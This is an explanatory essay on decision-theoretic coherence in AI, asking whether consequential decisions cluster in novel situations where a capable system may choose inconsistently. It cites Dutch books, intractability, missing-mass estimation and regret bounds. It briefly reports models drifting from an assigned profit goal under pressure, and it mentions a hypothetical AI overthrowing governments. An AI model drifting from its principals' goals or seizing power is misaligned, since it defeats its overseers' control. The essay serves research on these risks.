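# Whether High-Stakes Decisions Concentrate in Novel Situations, and How Coherent Advanced AI Will Be in Them

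## What do coherence, novelty and high stakes mean for an AI's decisions?

An agent that chooses consistently in common situations can leave its choices in rare ones inconsistent. On one view, this saves effort and does little harm, because the inconsistencies seldom come up. On the opposing view, it may do great harm, because the most consequential and irreversible choices are mostly unprecedented.

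Both views depend on ordinary words that researchers use in several ways, so this section defines them first. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that trades shares on someone's behalf.

### Coherence

The standard theory of consistent choice is expected utility. An agent assigns each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. The value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains this with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a coin, then give you an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 ×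 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so you should accept.

Few agents do such calculations, but an agent is still coherent if it chooses as if it had one consistent set of probabilities and one consistent ranking of outcomes, whatever process it uses to choose.

*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the usual example of how incoherence can harm an agent, adapted from an argument by Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they prefer to the one they are in. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, having spent $150 to end up where they started. Each ride made sense on its own, but no set of scores for the three cities could produce all three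 choices, because Berkeley would have to score higher than itself.

Exploitability is the willingness to accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. A taxi firm that knew this customer's preferences could collect $150 a lap. Yudkowsky claims that strong enough optimisation removes such behaviour. Exploitability is related to incoherence, but an agent can be incoherent without being exploitable. For example, an agent falls short of coherence if it neither prefers one of two options nor counts them equal. But if it can foresee the trades, it can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

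The traveller might also be sensible about everything except these three cities. Coherence is a property of a set of choices, so an agent can be coherent in some situations and not in others. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a program that stores the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, to avoid recomputing them. If the program has stored 3, 5 and 11 in a row, there is an error there, because 3 and 5 make 8, and anyone can see it without checking the other entries. Similarly, an agent that acts on stored judgements of value will do well until it reaches a situation where those judgements are corrupted.

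*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of this sort in several language models. They responded to the economic content of the options much like textbook rational agents, preferring more to less and rarely showing circular preferences, but features of the question with no economic meaning also affected their choices.

### Three things people call incoherence

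The traveller's preferences violate the axioms, the formal rules that consistent preferences and probabilities obey. Probabilities can violate them too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a share's return was to fall in various ranges. In one particularly bad case, a model put the chance of a small fall at 40% and of a small rise at 38.33%, but the chance of one or the other at 81.67%, although the two add up to 78.33%. A bettor could buy the two separate bets at the model's prices, sell the combined one, and make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the share did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and like the taxi circuit, it guarantees a loss to whoever is inconsistent.

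In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They took statements that a model had to choose between and rewrote each one in seven steps, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to plain A, should not then pick B over the improved A, because its preferences would be circular.

People also call an agent "incoherent" when it gives different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered one about its own disconnection differently on nearly every attempt. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a steady mistake. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that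 a broken model giving one fixed answer to every question would count as extremely coherent by this measure. A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* conceded in reply that the word had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact label.

A third use of the word concerns goals that change over time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news items and stakeholder messages pressed them to cut emissions. They scored drift from 0, when the whole budget was in shares that served the assigned goal, to 1, when it was all in shares that served the rival goal.

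These faults can occur separately. A traveller who rides the same losing circuit every morning violates the axioms but behaves predictably. Someone who saves everything in May and spends everything in June may have had a consistent ranking in each month, but a different one. And an agent that is indifferent between two options can pick a different one each time without breaking any axiom. The dispute over rare situations is mainly about violations of the axioms, though people often cite evidence about the other two faults as evidence of incoherence too.

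Incompetence is also different from incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but very inaccurate. Among the 15 models they tested, incoherence varied about a hundredfold, while forecasting error varied by only about a tenth. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

Coherence also does not make an agent's goals good. The coherence theorems do not settle what anyone should value, and as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, a consistent agent's probabilities and utilities could both be terrible. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) separates two ways for an AI to go wrong. It might consistently pursue the wrong goal, like the hypothetical system that overthrows governments to make more paperclips, or it might pursue no consistent goal at all. He also treats intelligence and coherence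 as separate scales, so a very intelligent system could have any degree of coherence.

### Stakes, irreversible decisions and decisive situations

The stakes of a decision are the difference in value between the best and worst options available. A passenger who can do nothing about a falling aircraft is in danger but has no high-stakes decision to make. When outcomes are uncertain, the value of an option is its expected utility, so even a small chance of ruin can make the stakes high. For example, the decision whether to insure a house beside a river can be high-stakes even if the river rarely floods.

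In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) define a high-stakes decision as one that has a large possible loss and is hard to reverse. It is more useful to treat these properties separately, because either can occur without the other. Burning a dinner is irreversible but does little harm, whereas a government that sets a tax badly may lose billions in one year and repeal the tax in the next.

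An irreversible decision is one whose bad outcome nobody can undo, so the decider cannot learn from the mistake and try again. The OECD cites the standard economics example of fishing fleets, since a trawler is hard to convert to another use. When the future is uncertain and more information is coming, delaying such a decision is valuable because the decider can learn more before committing. Economists call this quasi-option value. Irreversibility matters for another reason when an AI's answers vary. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many attempts at an exam question smooths out the variation, but an agent that has already sent money or deleted files usually cannot reset the world and take an average.

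In a decisive situation, one or a few choices settle who holds power or how events go for a long time. Japan's decision in 1941 to attack the United States is a clear example. A patient choosing a cancer treatment faces high stakes, and the choice may be irreversible, but the situation is not decisive in this sense.

### Novelty

A situation can be new because the exact input never appeared in the agent's training or experience. It can also be new in structure, meaning that its parts relate to one another in a way the agent has not encountered. Or the agent may never have had feedback on choices of that kind.

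In chess, a position can be new even when its structure is familiar. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on positions from 10 million online games. Only 14.7% of the positions in a sample of games from the following month had been in the training set, mostly from the opening moves. For a separate collection of chess puzzles the figure was 1.33%, yet the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Forks, pins and exposed kings recur in positions that have never occurred before. A chess variant in which pawns could capture backwards would have a new structure, even if the opening position looked the same.

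Whether a situation is novel depends on how it is described. Every war or merger is unprecedented when described in full detail, but has precedents if the description is loose enough. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires the level of description at which its learning carries over, and an outsider may not know which level that is. Anyone who argues that the most important decisions are new has to say under what description they are new.

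Missing feedback is easier to overlook, because the choice may be familiar. A homeowner can decline flood insurance every year for decades and never find out whether that was wise. Kunreuther and colleagues describe feedback on high-stakes choices as sparse and censored, and the feedback that does arrive can mislead. In one earthquake simulation, participants could pay for protective measures. When the measures were useless, people blamed the continuing damage on having spent too little, and spent more. They spent too little when the measures worked, because they took the lack of damage as a sign that earthquakes were not so dangerous.

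Distribution shift is a difference between the overall mix of situations in an agent's training and the mix it meets in use, so a single new situation does not amount to a shift. Most of the chess positions in the test were new, but they came from the same sort of games as the training positions. Ruoss and colleagues left the repeated positions in the test to avoid introducing a shift.

Many kinds of situation are so rare that an agent's training or experience contained few or no examples of them. Together, these make up the novel tail. Each may be very unlikely to arise, but there are so many that the agent will sooner or later meet some of them, even without any distribution shift.

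### Reasoning in advance and reasoning on the spot

Amortised decision-making is one of two ways an agent can prepare for its decisions. The agent does the slow reasoning once, in training, and uses what it learned to answer later cases quickly. The stored Fibonacci numbers are a tiny example, and the chess network is a much larger one. To produce its training data, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, evaluate some 15 billion moves, which would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The finished network scores each legal move without searching and plays the one with the best score. It reached grandmaster level against people in fast online games.

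Deliberation at run time means using computation to work out a particular decision when it arises. A chess engine does this by searching ahead from the position on the board, and a "reasoning" language model does it by writing out many intermediate steps before it answers.

Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, can play with or without search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, its best version without search had a rating of 2418. With search, using 400 simulated lines of play per move, it had a rating of 2858. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 440 higher than an opponent takes about 93% of the points in their games.

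The two methods usually work together. Leela's search uses the network's quick evaluations of the positions it reaches instead of following every line to the end of the game. So even when an engine searches from an unfamiliar position, it draws on what it learned from familiar ones.

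## Why might a capable AI be left incoherent in rare situations?

Developers put a lot of effort into making AI systems more capable, and much of that effort should also remove incoherence. Yudkowsky's Arbital article explains why. If a system keeps paying for circular taxi rides, its programmers may notice the wasted money and correct the behaviour, a training process that rewards good results may make it less common, or the system may notice the losses and change its own habits. None of this requires anyone to know or care about the axioms, as long as the inconsistency produces a visible loss.

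Yudkowsky adds that optimisation will remove an inconsistency only if doing so takes a reasonable amount of computing, and that it may leave a harmless one because fixing it would not justify even a tiny amount. His claim about advanced AI is therefore fairly modest. He expects that people will be unable to predict any large, specific inconsistency in its behaviour, because the AI can easily find and fix any that a person can easily foresee.

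Lesser faults would remain. For example, a mathematically able agent might give one probability that a theorem is true, then give a higher probability that the theorem and a helpful lemma are both true, because hearing the lemma made a proof seem more likely. This is incoherent because two statements cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

The case for tolerating incoherence in rare situations is that making an AI consistent everywhere would take a lot of resources, and inconsistency in these situations would seldom do harm because they hardly ever arise.

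### How much harm does exploitability do?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. He argues that AI systems roughly as capable as humans, or more so, would tend to become less exploitable through developers' work, competition between systems and the use of AI to improve AI. But he doubts that they would become immune, because the drawbacks of immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

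Some successful institutions are exploitable in theory. Many company boards decide by majority vote, even though they face ruthless competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. A democracy's preferences can also cycle over time, if successive governments prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Boards go on voting and democracies survive among rival states, so Bales infers that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He offers this only as suggestive evidence. A board could also stop and discuss the matter if it found itself paying to switch between plans and ending up back where it started.

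AI developers may have reasons to allow such cycles. When they train chatbots on human feedback, they usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to give each answer a score. Scores can always be ranked, so this method assumes no cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes newer methods that drop this assumption, partly to accommodate the combined preferences of many people. It reports that no study had yet run the standard consistency tests on models trained with these methods.

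Bales also points out that an AI with inconsistent preferences may never be exploited. Someone would have to know about the inconsistency, want to take advantage of it, and be able to do so. If it concerns a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit it. Even without anyone planning it, events could lead the AI through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, but Bales thinks that this justifies only limited protection. An adversary can also use methods that work on coherent victims too. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and states threaten force.

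Research on people gives some support for this. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, found little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they fail to learn to avoid it when it does. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, also found little sign of measurable harm in the literature. But people can learn from a harmful mistake only if they get another chance, so this is better evidence about frequent choices than about rare ones. Gigerenzer also notes that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, limited the axioms to "small worlds", in which the decider knows every possible future state and its consequences, which is rarely true of unprecedented decisions.

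An incoherent agent can also protect itself by deciding about several offers together. The taxi traveller, weighing all three rides at once, would see that they lead back to Berkeley and would stay there. Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that a competent agent can be exploited this way only if it decides each issue separately. Deciding jointly is harder when the offers come at different times, because the agent has to weigh complicated combinations and commit itself in advance. Rabinowicz argues that knowing the schedule of offers does not protect an agent that still makes a separate choice at each step, and an agent facing an offer it never imagined lacks even that knowledge.

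### What would full coherence cost?

Bales gives three reasons why preventing exploitation has drawbacks, so it may not be worthwhile if exploitation is unlikely. The most straightforward is that developers could spend the effort on something else. For instance, a better understanding of the stock market might save an AI more money than more consistent preferences would.

An incoherent AI that helps to build its successor could also have a reason not to make that successor coherent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as spending money to make things worse.

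Coherence also requires computation. Some problems are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows so fast with their size that only small cases are feasible. Maximising expected utility is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. It might seem that an agent could avoid this difficulty by behaving as if it maximised expected utility without doing the calculations, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics.

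van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, show why this does not work. If some process quickly produced the right choice in every case, it would be a fast way of solving the intractable problem, whatever the process looked like inside. On the widely accepted conjecture that P does not equal NP, there is no such way. Amortised decision-making does not escape the problem either. Evolution or learning could store the answers to many familiar cases, but not to an unlimited number of possible ones, and particularly not to those that have never come up. Even approximate answers are intractable for many of these problems.

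An agent may still be able to choose optimally within a restricted range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues return to the bird, which flies well in normal weather but may fail in a storm with exceptionally fast and complex winds. Within its normal range, such an agent looks just like one that always chooses optimally, but its choices outside that range are not guaranteed to resemble the optimal ones.

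In *Tractable Choice*, Camara illustrates the compromise with a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year to solve the other 1%. Someone who cannot wait a year could run it for a minute and settle for a worse option if it has not finished. Their choices would be optimal 99% of the time.

Camara also proves that incoherence can sometimes be an advantage, even by the decision-maker's own standards. He considers people who make many choices at once, like an investor choosing among thousands of shares. If another standard conjecture about hard problems is true, then for many goals no fast method can both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff and make choices that maximise some consistent utility function. But if the investor violates the axioms, some fast methods guarantee at least half of the best payoff.

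Bales concludes that AI may approximate expected-utility maximisation only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or perhaps only in those where people are most likely to exploit it. The first possibility is quite plausible because developers cannot train a system on every scenario, and training does not reward consistency in scenarios it leaves out. Still, training on a broad enough range of scenarios might produce an agent that maximises expected utility in unfamiliar ones too.

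Developers may also accept incoherence because removing it would take more computing than it is worth. This reason weakens as computing gets cheaper. A developer could keep acting as if computing were expensive for the sake of safety, but would risk losing business to competitors who did not.

### Does better judgement bring more inconsistency?

Developers may put up with incoherence to save effort, but Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that it can also come from making better decisions. Suppose you are choosing between cars. A simple rule is to buy the cheapest and consider safety only if the prices are equal. This rule is consistent, but if you followed it, you would buy a dangerous car to save a few dollars. A more sensible rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases, unless the safety ratings are within one star of each other.

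The sensible rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The rule favors A over B and B over C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so between those two the rule favors C.

Using several decision methods can have the same effect. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the longer paper behind this argument, Thorstad describes a shopper who carefully chooses a brand of muesli and then buys it every week out of habit, while the boxes shrink and the price rises. Eventually the shopper reconsiders and switches to granola. The last two choices are inconsistent, because neither cereal changed between them. A shopper who always bought the highest-quality cereal would be more consistent,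 but would still be buying the muesli despite the smaller boxes and higher price.

Thorstad adds that people reasonably think harder about a decision when more is at stake, and that this can also make them inconsistent. An AI that usually answers quickly but thinks longer about important decisions may therefore contradict its everyday choices, and its more considered answer may be the better one.

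The trade-off between accuracy and coherence concerns methods of reaching judgements. But once an agent has an inconsistent set of probabilities, moving them towards the nearest consistent set makes them more accurate on common measures, whatever turns out to be true. Thorstad does not claim that accuracy and coherence always conflict, and they mostly went together in the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

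### When are inconsistent choices cheap?

The loss from a bad choice is the difference in value between the option chosen and the best one available. If two options are almost equally good, the agent loses little by picking the worse one, and finding out which is better may take more effort than it is worth. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour "near-rational" when it falls only slightly short of the best.

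A small error often loses little value, because value changes very little around the best choice. Suppose a shop's daily profit in dollars is 100 − (p − 10)², where p is the price it charges. The best price is $10, which gives a profit of $100. A price of $10.10 costs the shop only one cent a day, but a price of $15 costs it $25. The second error is 50 times as large as the first and costs 2,500 times as much.

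A mistake may harm other people more than the person who makes it. Investors who slightly misjudge a share's value may each lose almost nothing, but together they can make its price less reliable for everyone else.

Language models sometimes choose in a way that keeps most errors small. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices follow the logit rule. With two options, the chance that it picks the one it scores lower is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap between the scores. This happens about 47% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and less than 1% of the time when the gap is 5.

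So when the model fails to choose the option it scores highest, it mostly chooses one with a similar score. These slips do little harm if the scores reflect what the options are worth, but in an unfamiliar situation the scores may be wrong. The model could give similar scores to a harmless option and a disastrous one, or confidently prefer the disastrous one.

The Allais paradox shows how the same inconsistency in someone's choices can lose them a little money or a lot. In Yudkowsky's version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. But the second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a tenth, so no single utility function allows both choices. Yudkowsky describes how a trader could use this to take two cents from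 someone.

The real loss may be very different from two cents, even when the choices are equally inconsistent. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of v. If v is 1.12, the 90% chance of $5 million is worth 1.008, so taking the certain million loses only 0.008. If v is 3, the 90% chance is worth 2.7, and the same mistake loses 1.7, which is more than the million itself is worth.

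### Is there still pressure towards coherence?

Some critics of coherence arguments say we can learn nothing from them about how an AI will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground could want exactly that sequence of twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour.

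She imagines an AI assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and cannot go to the classes. The assistant might have wanted this sequence. But if it wanted to get you a good membership and save you money, and weighed these aims differently at each step, then it, you and its makers all have a reason to change how it weighs them.

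Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: the agent could reform itself, its makers or the training process could make it more coherent, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. None of these requires anyone to exploit the agent. Incoherence can be harmful even without an exploiter, as when a company wastes effort by repeatedly switching between chief executives with different plans.

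Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. Bales accepts that AI will face some of this pressure, and that it will be greatest in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

In rare situations, the pressure to be coherent is probably much weaker. Developers cannot correct an inconsistency they have never seen, and an AI gains no competitive advantage from being consistent in situations that have not arisen. An AI that reformed itself might still fix a general fault before it caused a loss. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced agent to discover the coherence theorems and recognise the general pattern, as humans have, but knowing the theorems has not made humans coherent.

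### The hidden premise

Yudkowsky makes an exception for inconsistencies that do no damage. The case for tolerating rare inconsistencies fits that exception only if rare situations carry no more than a proportionate share of the stakes.

If the 1% of problems that Camara's shortcut gets wrong have 1% of the total stakes, someone who uses it loses at most 1% of what they could have gained. But if those problems include whether to start a war or sell the company, they could lose almost everything despite choosing optimally 99% of the time.

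Protecting an AI only where people are likely to exploit it would not solve this, because a government deciding whether to go to war may lose everything even if nobody offers it a series of bad trades. The other arguments for tolerating incoherence don't support the premise either. Intractability makes coherence hard to achieve everywhere, and the success of voting boards suggests that some incoherence is tolerable, but neither point shows how much is at stake where an AI would remain incoherent.

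## When do rare decisions account for most of the cost?

A simple formula shows how much the stakes have to rise in rare situations before incoherence there becomes expensive. For each kind of situation, multiply how often it arises by how much is at stake and by the agent's incoherence rate, which is the share of such decisions in which it departs from coherence at a cost to itself. Then add up the results:

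expected loss = sum, over all kinds of situation, of (frequency × stakes × incoherence rate)

The formula treats every incoherent choice as losing the full stakes, as if the agent always picked the worst option instead of the best. Most incoherent choices lose less. If they lose the same fraction in every kind of situation, the total loss is smaller but each kind's share of it is unchanged. However, the formula probably understates the share from rare situations, because an agent is more likely to badly misjudge the value of unfamiliar options.

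### An agent that makes 10,000 decisions

Suppose an agent makes 9,900 familiar decisions and 100 novel ones, and is incoherent in 1% of the familiar decisions and 20% of the novel ones. If each incoherent decision loses one unit, the agent should expect to lose 99 units in the familiar decisions (9,900 × 0.01) and 20 in the novel ones (100 × 0.2). The novel decisions then account for 17% of the expected loss.

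If the novel decisions have five times the stakes of the familiar ones, they account for 100 units of loss, about half of the total. At fifty times the stakes, they account for 1,000 units, or 91% of the total.

Suppose the developer could make the agent fully coherent in novel situations for 30 units. If novel and familiar decisions had equal stakes, this would be a waste, because it would save only 20 units. It becomes worthwhile once the novel decisions have more than one and a half times the stakes of the familiar ones, well before they account for most of the loss. At fifty times the stakes, it would save 1,000 units.

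It may be hard to tell from experience which of these cases applies. Average stakes of 50 could mean that 99 of the novel decisions have stakes of 1 and the other has stakes of 4,901. The agent has an 80% chance of getting that decision right, in which case it should lose about 119 units overall, the same as if all the stakes had been equal. If it gets the decision wrong, it should lose about 5,020. So four out of five developers in this position would see no reason in their agent's losses to pay for the repair.

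### What if the stakes keep rising with rarity?

Real situations range from familiar to novel, so a more realistic model ranks every kind of situation from the most common to the rarest. Suppose frequency is proportional to rank to the power −2, so the tenth most common kind arises a hundredth as often as the most common, and stakes are proportional to rank to the power b. If b is 0, every kind has the same stakes, and if b is 0.5, the hundredth most common kind has ten times the stakes of the most common.

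Finally, suppose that training covers the 1,000 most common kinds. Multiplying each kind's frequency by its stakes gives its rank to the power b − 2. Comparing the sum of these products for the kinds outside training with the sum for all kinds shows how much training leaves out. The last column of the table applies the first example's incoherence rates, 1% inside training and 20% outside it.

| b | Stakes of the 1,000th kind (most common = 1) | Share of stakes-weighted frequency outside training | Share of expected loss outside training |
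|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.06% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 501 | 47% | 95% |

The situations outside training account for most of the loss once b reaches about 0.6.

From b = 1 upwards, the sum diverges, meaning it grows without limit as you include rarer kinds. At b = 1, the kinds ranked 10,001 to 100,000 are about a hundred times rarer than those ranked 1,001 to 10,000 and have ten times the stakes, so each contributes a tenth as much. But there are ten times as many of them, so the two groups contribute about the same amount, as does each later group of ten times as many kinds.

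This does not require stakes to rise especially steeply with rarity. At b = 1, a kind of situation that is a hundred times rarer than another matters only ten times as much. The threshold is lower if frequency falls more slowly. For example, if frequency falls as rank to the power −1.5, the sum diverges when b is 0.5 or more.

There are finitely many kinds of situation, and no decision has infinite stakes, so the sum is finite. The point where it stops matters a lot when b is high. If b is 0.9, the share of stakes-weighted frequency outside training is 31% with a million kinds of situation, compared with 47% for an infinite sum. If b is 1, the share is 48% with a million kinds and 65% with a billion.

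When b is high, broader training also removes a smaller fraction of the uncovered share. Covering 10,000 kinds instead of 1,000 reduces that share by two-thirds when b is 0.5 (from 2.4% to 0.8%), but by only about a fifth when b is 0.9 (from 47% to 38%).

Two people could therefore agree about how often an AI meets unfamiliar situations and how incoherent it is in them, but still disagree about whether this matters if they assume different values of b. Nobody has measured b, even for human decisions. Its value also depends on how you sort situations into kinds. If you count each war as its own kind but all dinners as one kind, you will find that stakes rise steeply with rarity.

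### How much has training missed?

The frequency of new kinds of decisions is easier to estimate than their stakes. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing some balls and putting each one back, you want to know the chance that the next has a colour you haven't seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of colours you have seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 10,000 past decisions include six that were the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next decision will be of a new kind is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%.

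This works because you can treat each past draw as if it were the next one. A ball would have surprised someone who had seen only the others if its colour doesn't appear among them, so the surprising balls are exactly those whose colour appears once.

The estimate does not account for stakes. In the power-law model, the chance that the next decision falls outside training is 0.06% whatever the value of b. A developer could know this chance exactly and still not know whether the situations missing from training have 0.06% of the stakes-weighted frequency or 47%.

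Software testers face the same limitation. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines a program's residual risk as the probability that the next test reveals a bug. By this measure, a misaligned button and a fault that deletes customers' files count equally. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing approach to deployed machine-learning systems, and counts conditions with too few examples as well as those with none. This count is a better guide to where a system will be unreliable, but it doesn't measure how much an error would matter.

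*Missing g-mass* (Chandra and Thangaraj, 2021) generalises the missing mass by applying a function to the probability of each unseen kind before adding them up. The function could include the stakes if they depended only on frequency. In the power-law model, a kind's frequency multiplied by its stakes is proportional to its frequency to the power 1 − b/2, so you would already have to know b to choose the function.

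Researchers can sometimes measure value separately from novelty. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this on benchmarks, with one set of curves for the chance that the next item is new and another for the value of additional items. A developer would need a comparable score for unprecedented decisions, including those nobody has faced yet. The paper also shows that sorting items into kinds is hard. Its strict method counts paraphrases as different items, so more items look new, while looser grouping of the same data gives limited estimates of how many kinds there are.

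Even the frequency estimate may not be precise enough when the stakes are high. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes that the Good-Turing estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find better estimators, but the average squared error of these estimators was still about 80% of Good-Turing's.

The missing mass also depends on the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an upper bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that it exceeds its average by ε or more, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the chance of an excess of at least three percentage points is at most about 0.01%, but for one percentage point the bound is a much weaker 37%. An excess that small could still matter, because novel decisions in the first example made up only 1% of the total and, at fifty times the stakes, caused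 91% of the loss.

To estimate expected loss accurately, you need a small relative error in the probabilities, not just a small absolute one. If the true chance of a disastrous kind of situation is 0.01% and you estimate it at 0.001%, you are off by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but your estimate of the expected loss is a tenth of the true value. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, no method can reliably learn the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes not yet observed, to within a given relative error.

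### Why don't long-run guarantees protect a single decision?

Some learning methods have mathematical guarantees that an agent will eventually choose well, even if nobody can list the situations it will meet. Most of these guarantees concern regret, which is how much less total reward the agent gets than it would have got from the best available strategy. A method is called "no-regret" if the average regret per decision approaches zero over time. A typical bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, this allows a total regret of 1,000 after a million decisions, or an average of 0.001 per decision.

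Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that a no-regret agent can make any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as its average regret goes to zero. Many of the guarantees also assume that the reward from each decision lies between 0 and 1. If one unit represented the worst possible loss, so that a decisive situation fit into that range, the bound of 1,000 units would allow a thousand such losses.

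Regret can also miss the harm from a choice that has permanent effects. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example in which the first action determines all later losses. If the agent starts with the wrong action, it loses one unit in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing. An agent with a 50% chance of starting with the wrong action should expect to lose about 500 units over 1,000 rounds. It could have avoided the whole loss by starting with the right action, but its regret on the standard definition is zero. That definition compares each action with the alternatives available at that point, and after the first round they all lead to the same loss.

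Arora and colleagues propose "policy regret", which compares what the agent lost with what it would have lost by following another strategy from the start. They prove that no method can keep policy regret low in every environment. But they can convert an ordinary no-regret method into one with low policy regret if the effects of each action, including a mistake, wear off after a fixed number of rounds.

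Guarantees of coherence have a similar weakness. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A system is called a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits at its prices. The probabilities of a logical inductor become coherent in the limit.

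Logical inductors can learn relationships between statements before they know which are true. For example, if exactly one of three statements about each run of a program must be true, the three probabilities will eventually add up to about 1, even while the program's output is hard to predict. The proof uses a hypothetical trader who makes a fixed profit whenever the total is too far from 1. If this happened infinitely often, the trader's profits would be unlimited, which the criterion rules out. It could still happen a thousand times, because the profits would be finite.

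Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if all its probabilities are set to zero on the 23rd day. If it had to make an irreversible decision that day, its coherence in the limit would not help. This doesn't show that the particular algorithm they built would behave so badly, but meeting the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee reasonable probabilities on any given day. They acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long convergence takes.

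Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a related idea to decisions. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent must test the hypothesis repeatedly by taking the recommended option. The agent learns to avoid Dutch books only in the limit, and it may choose badly at the start.

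This is reasonable when the agent is learning to bet on the digits of π, one of the paper's examples, because each bad bet loses a little and the agent learns from it. But if testing a hypothesis means starting a war, the agent cannot repeat the test and average the results.

### Can an agent learn when some mistakes are permanent?

Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent cannot find out which is which without trying one, and by then it may be too late to switch. No learning method can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Most research assumes the agent can recover from any mistake. The alternatives are to give it enough knowledge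 in advance or let it ask for help.

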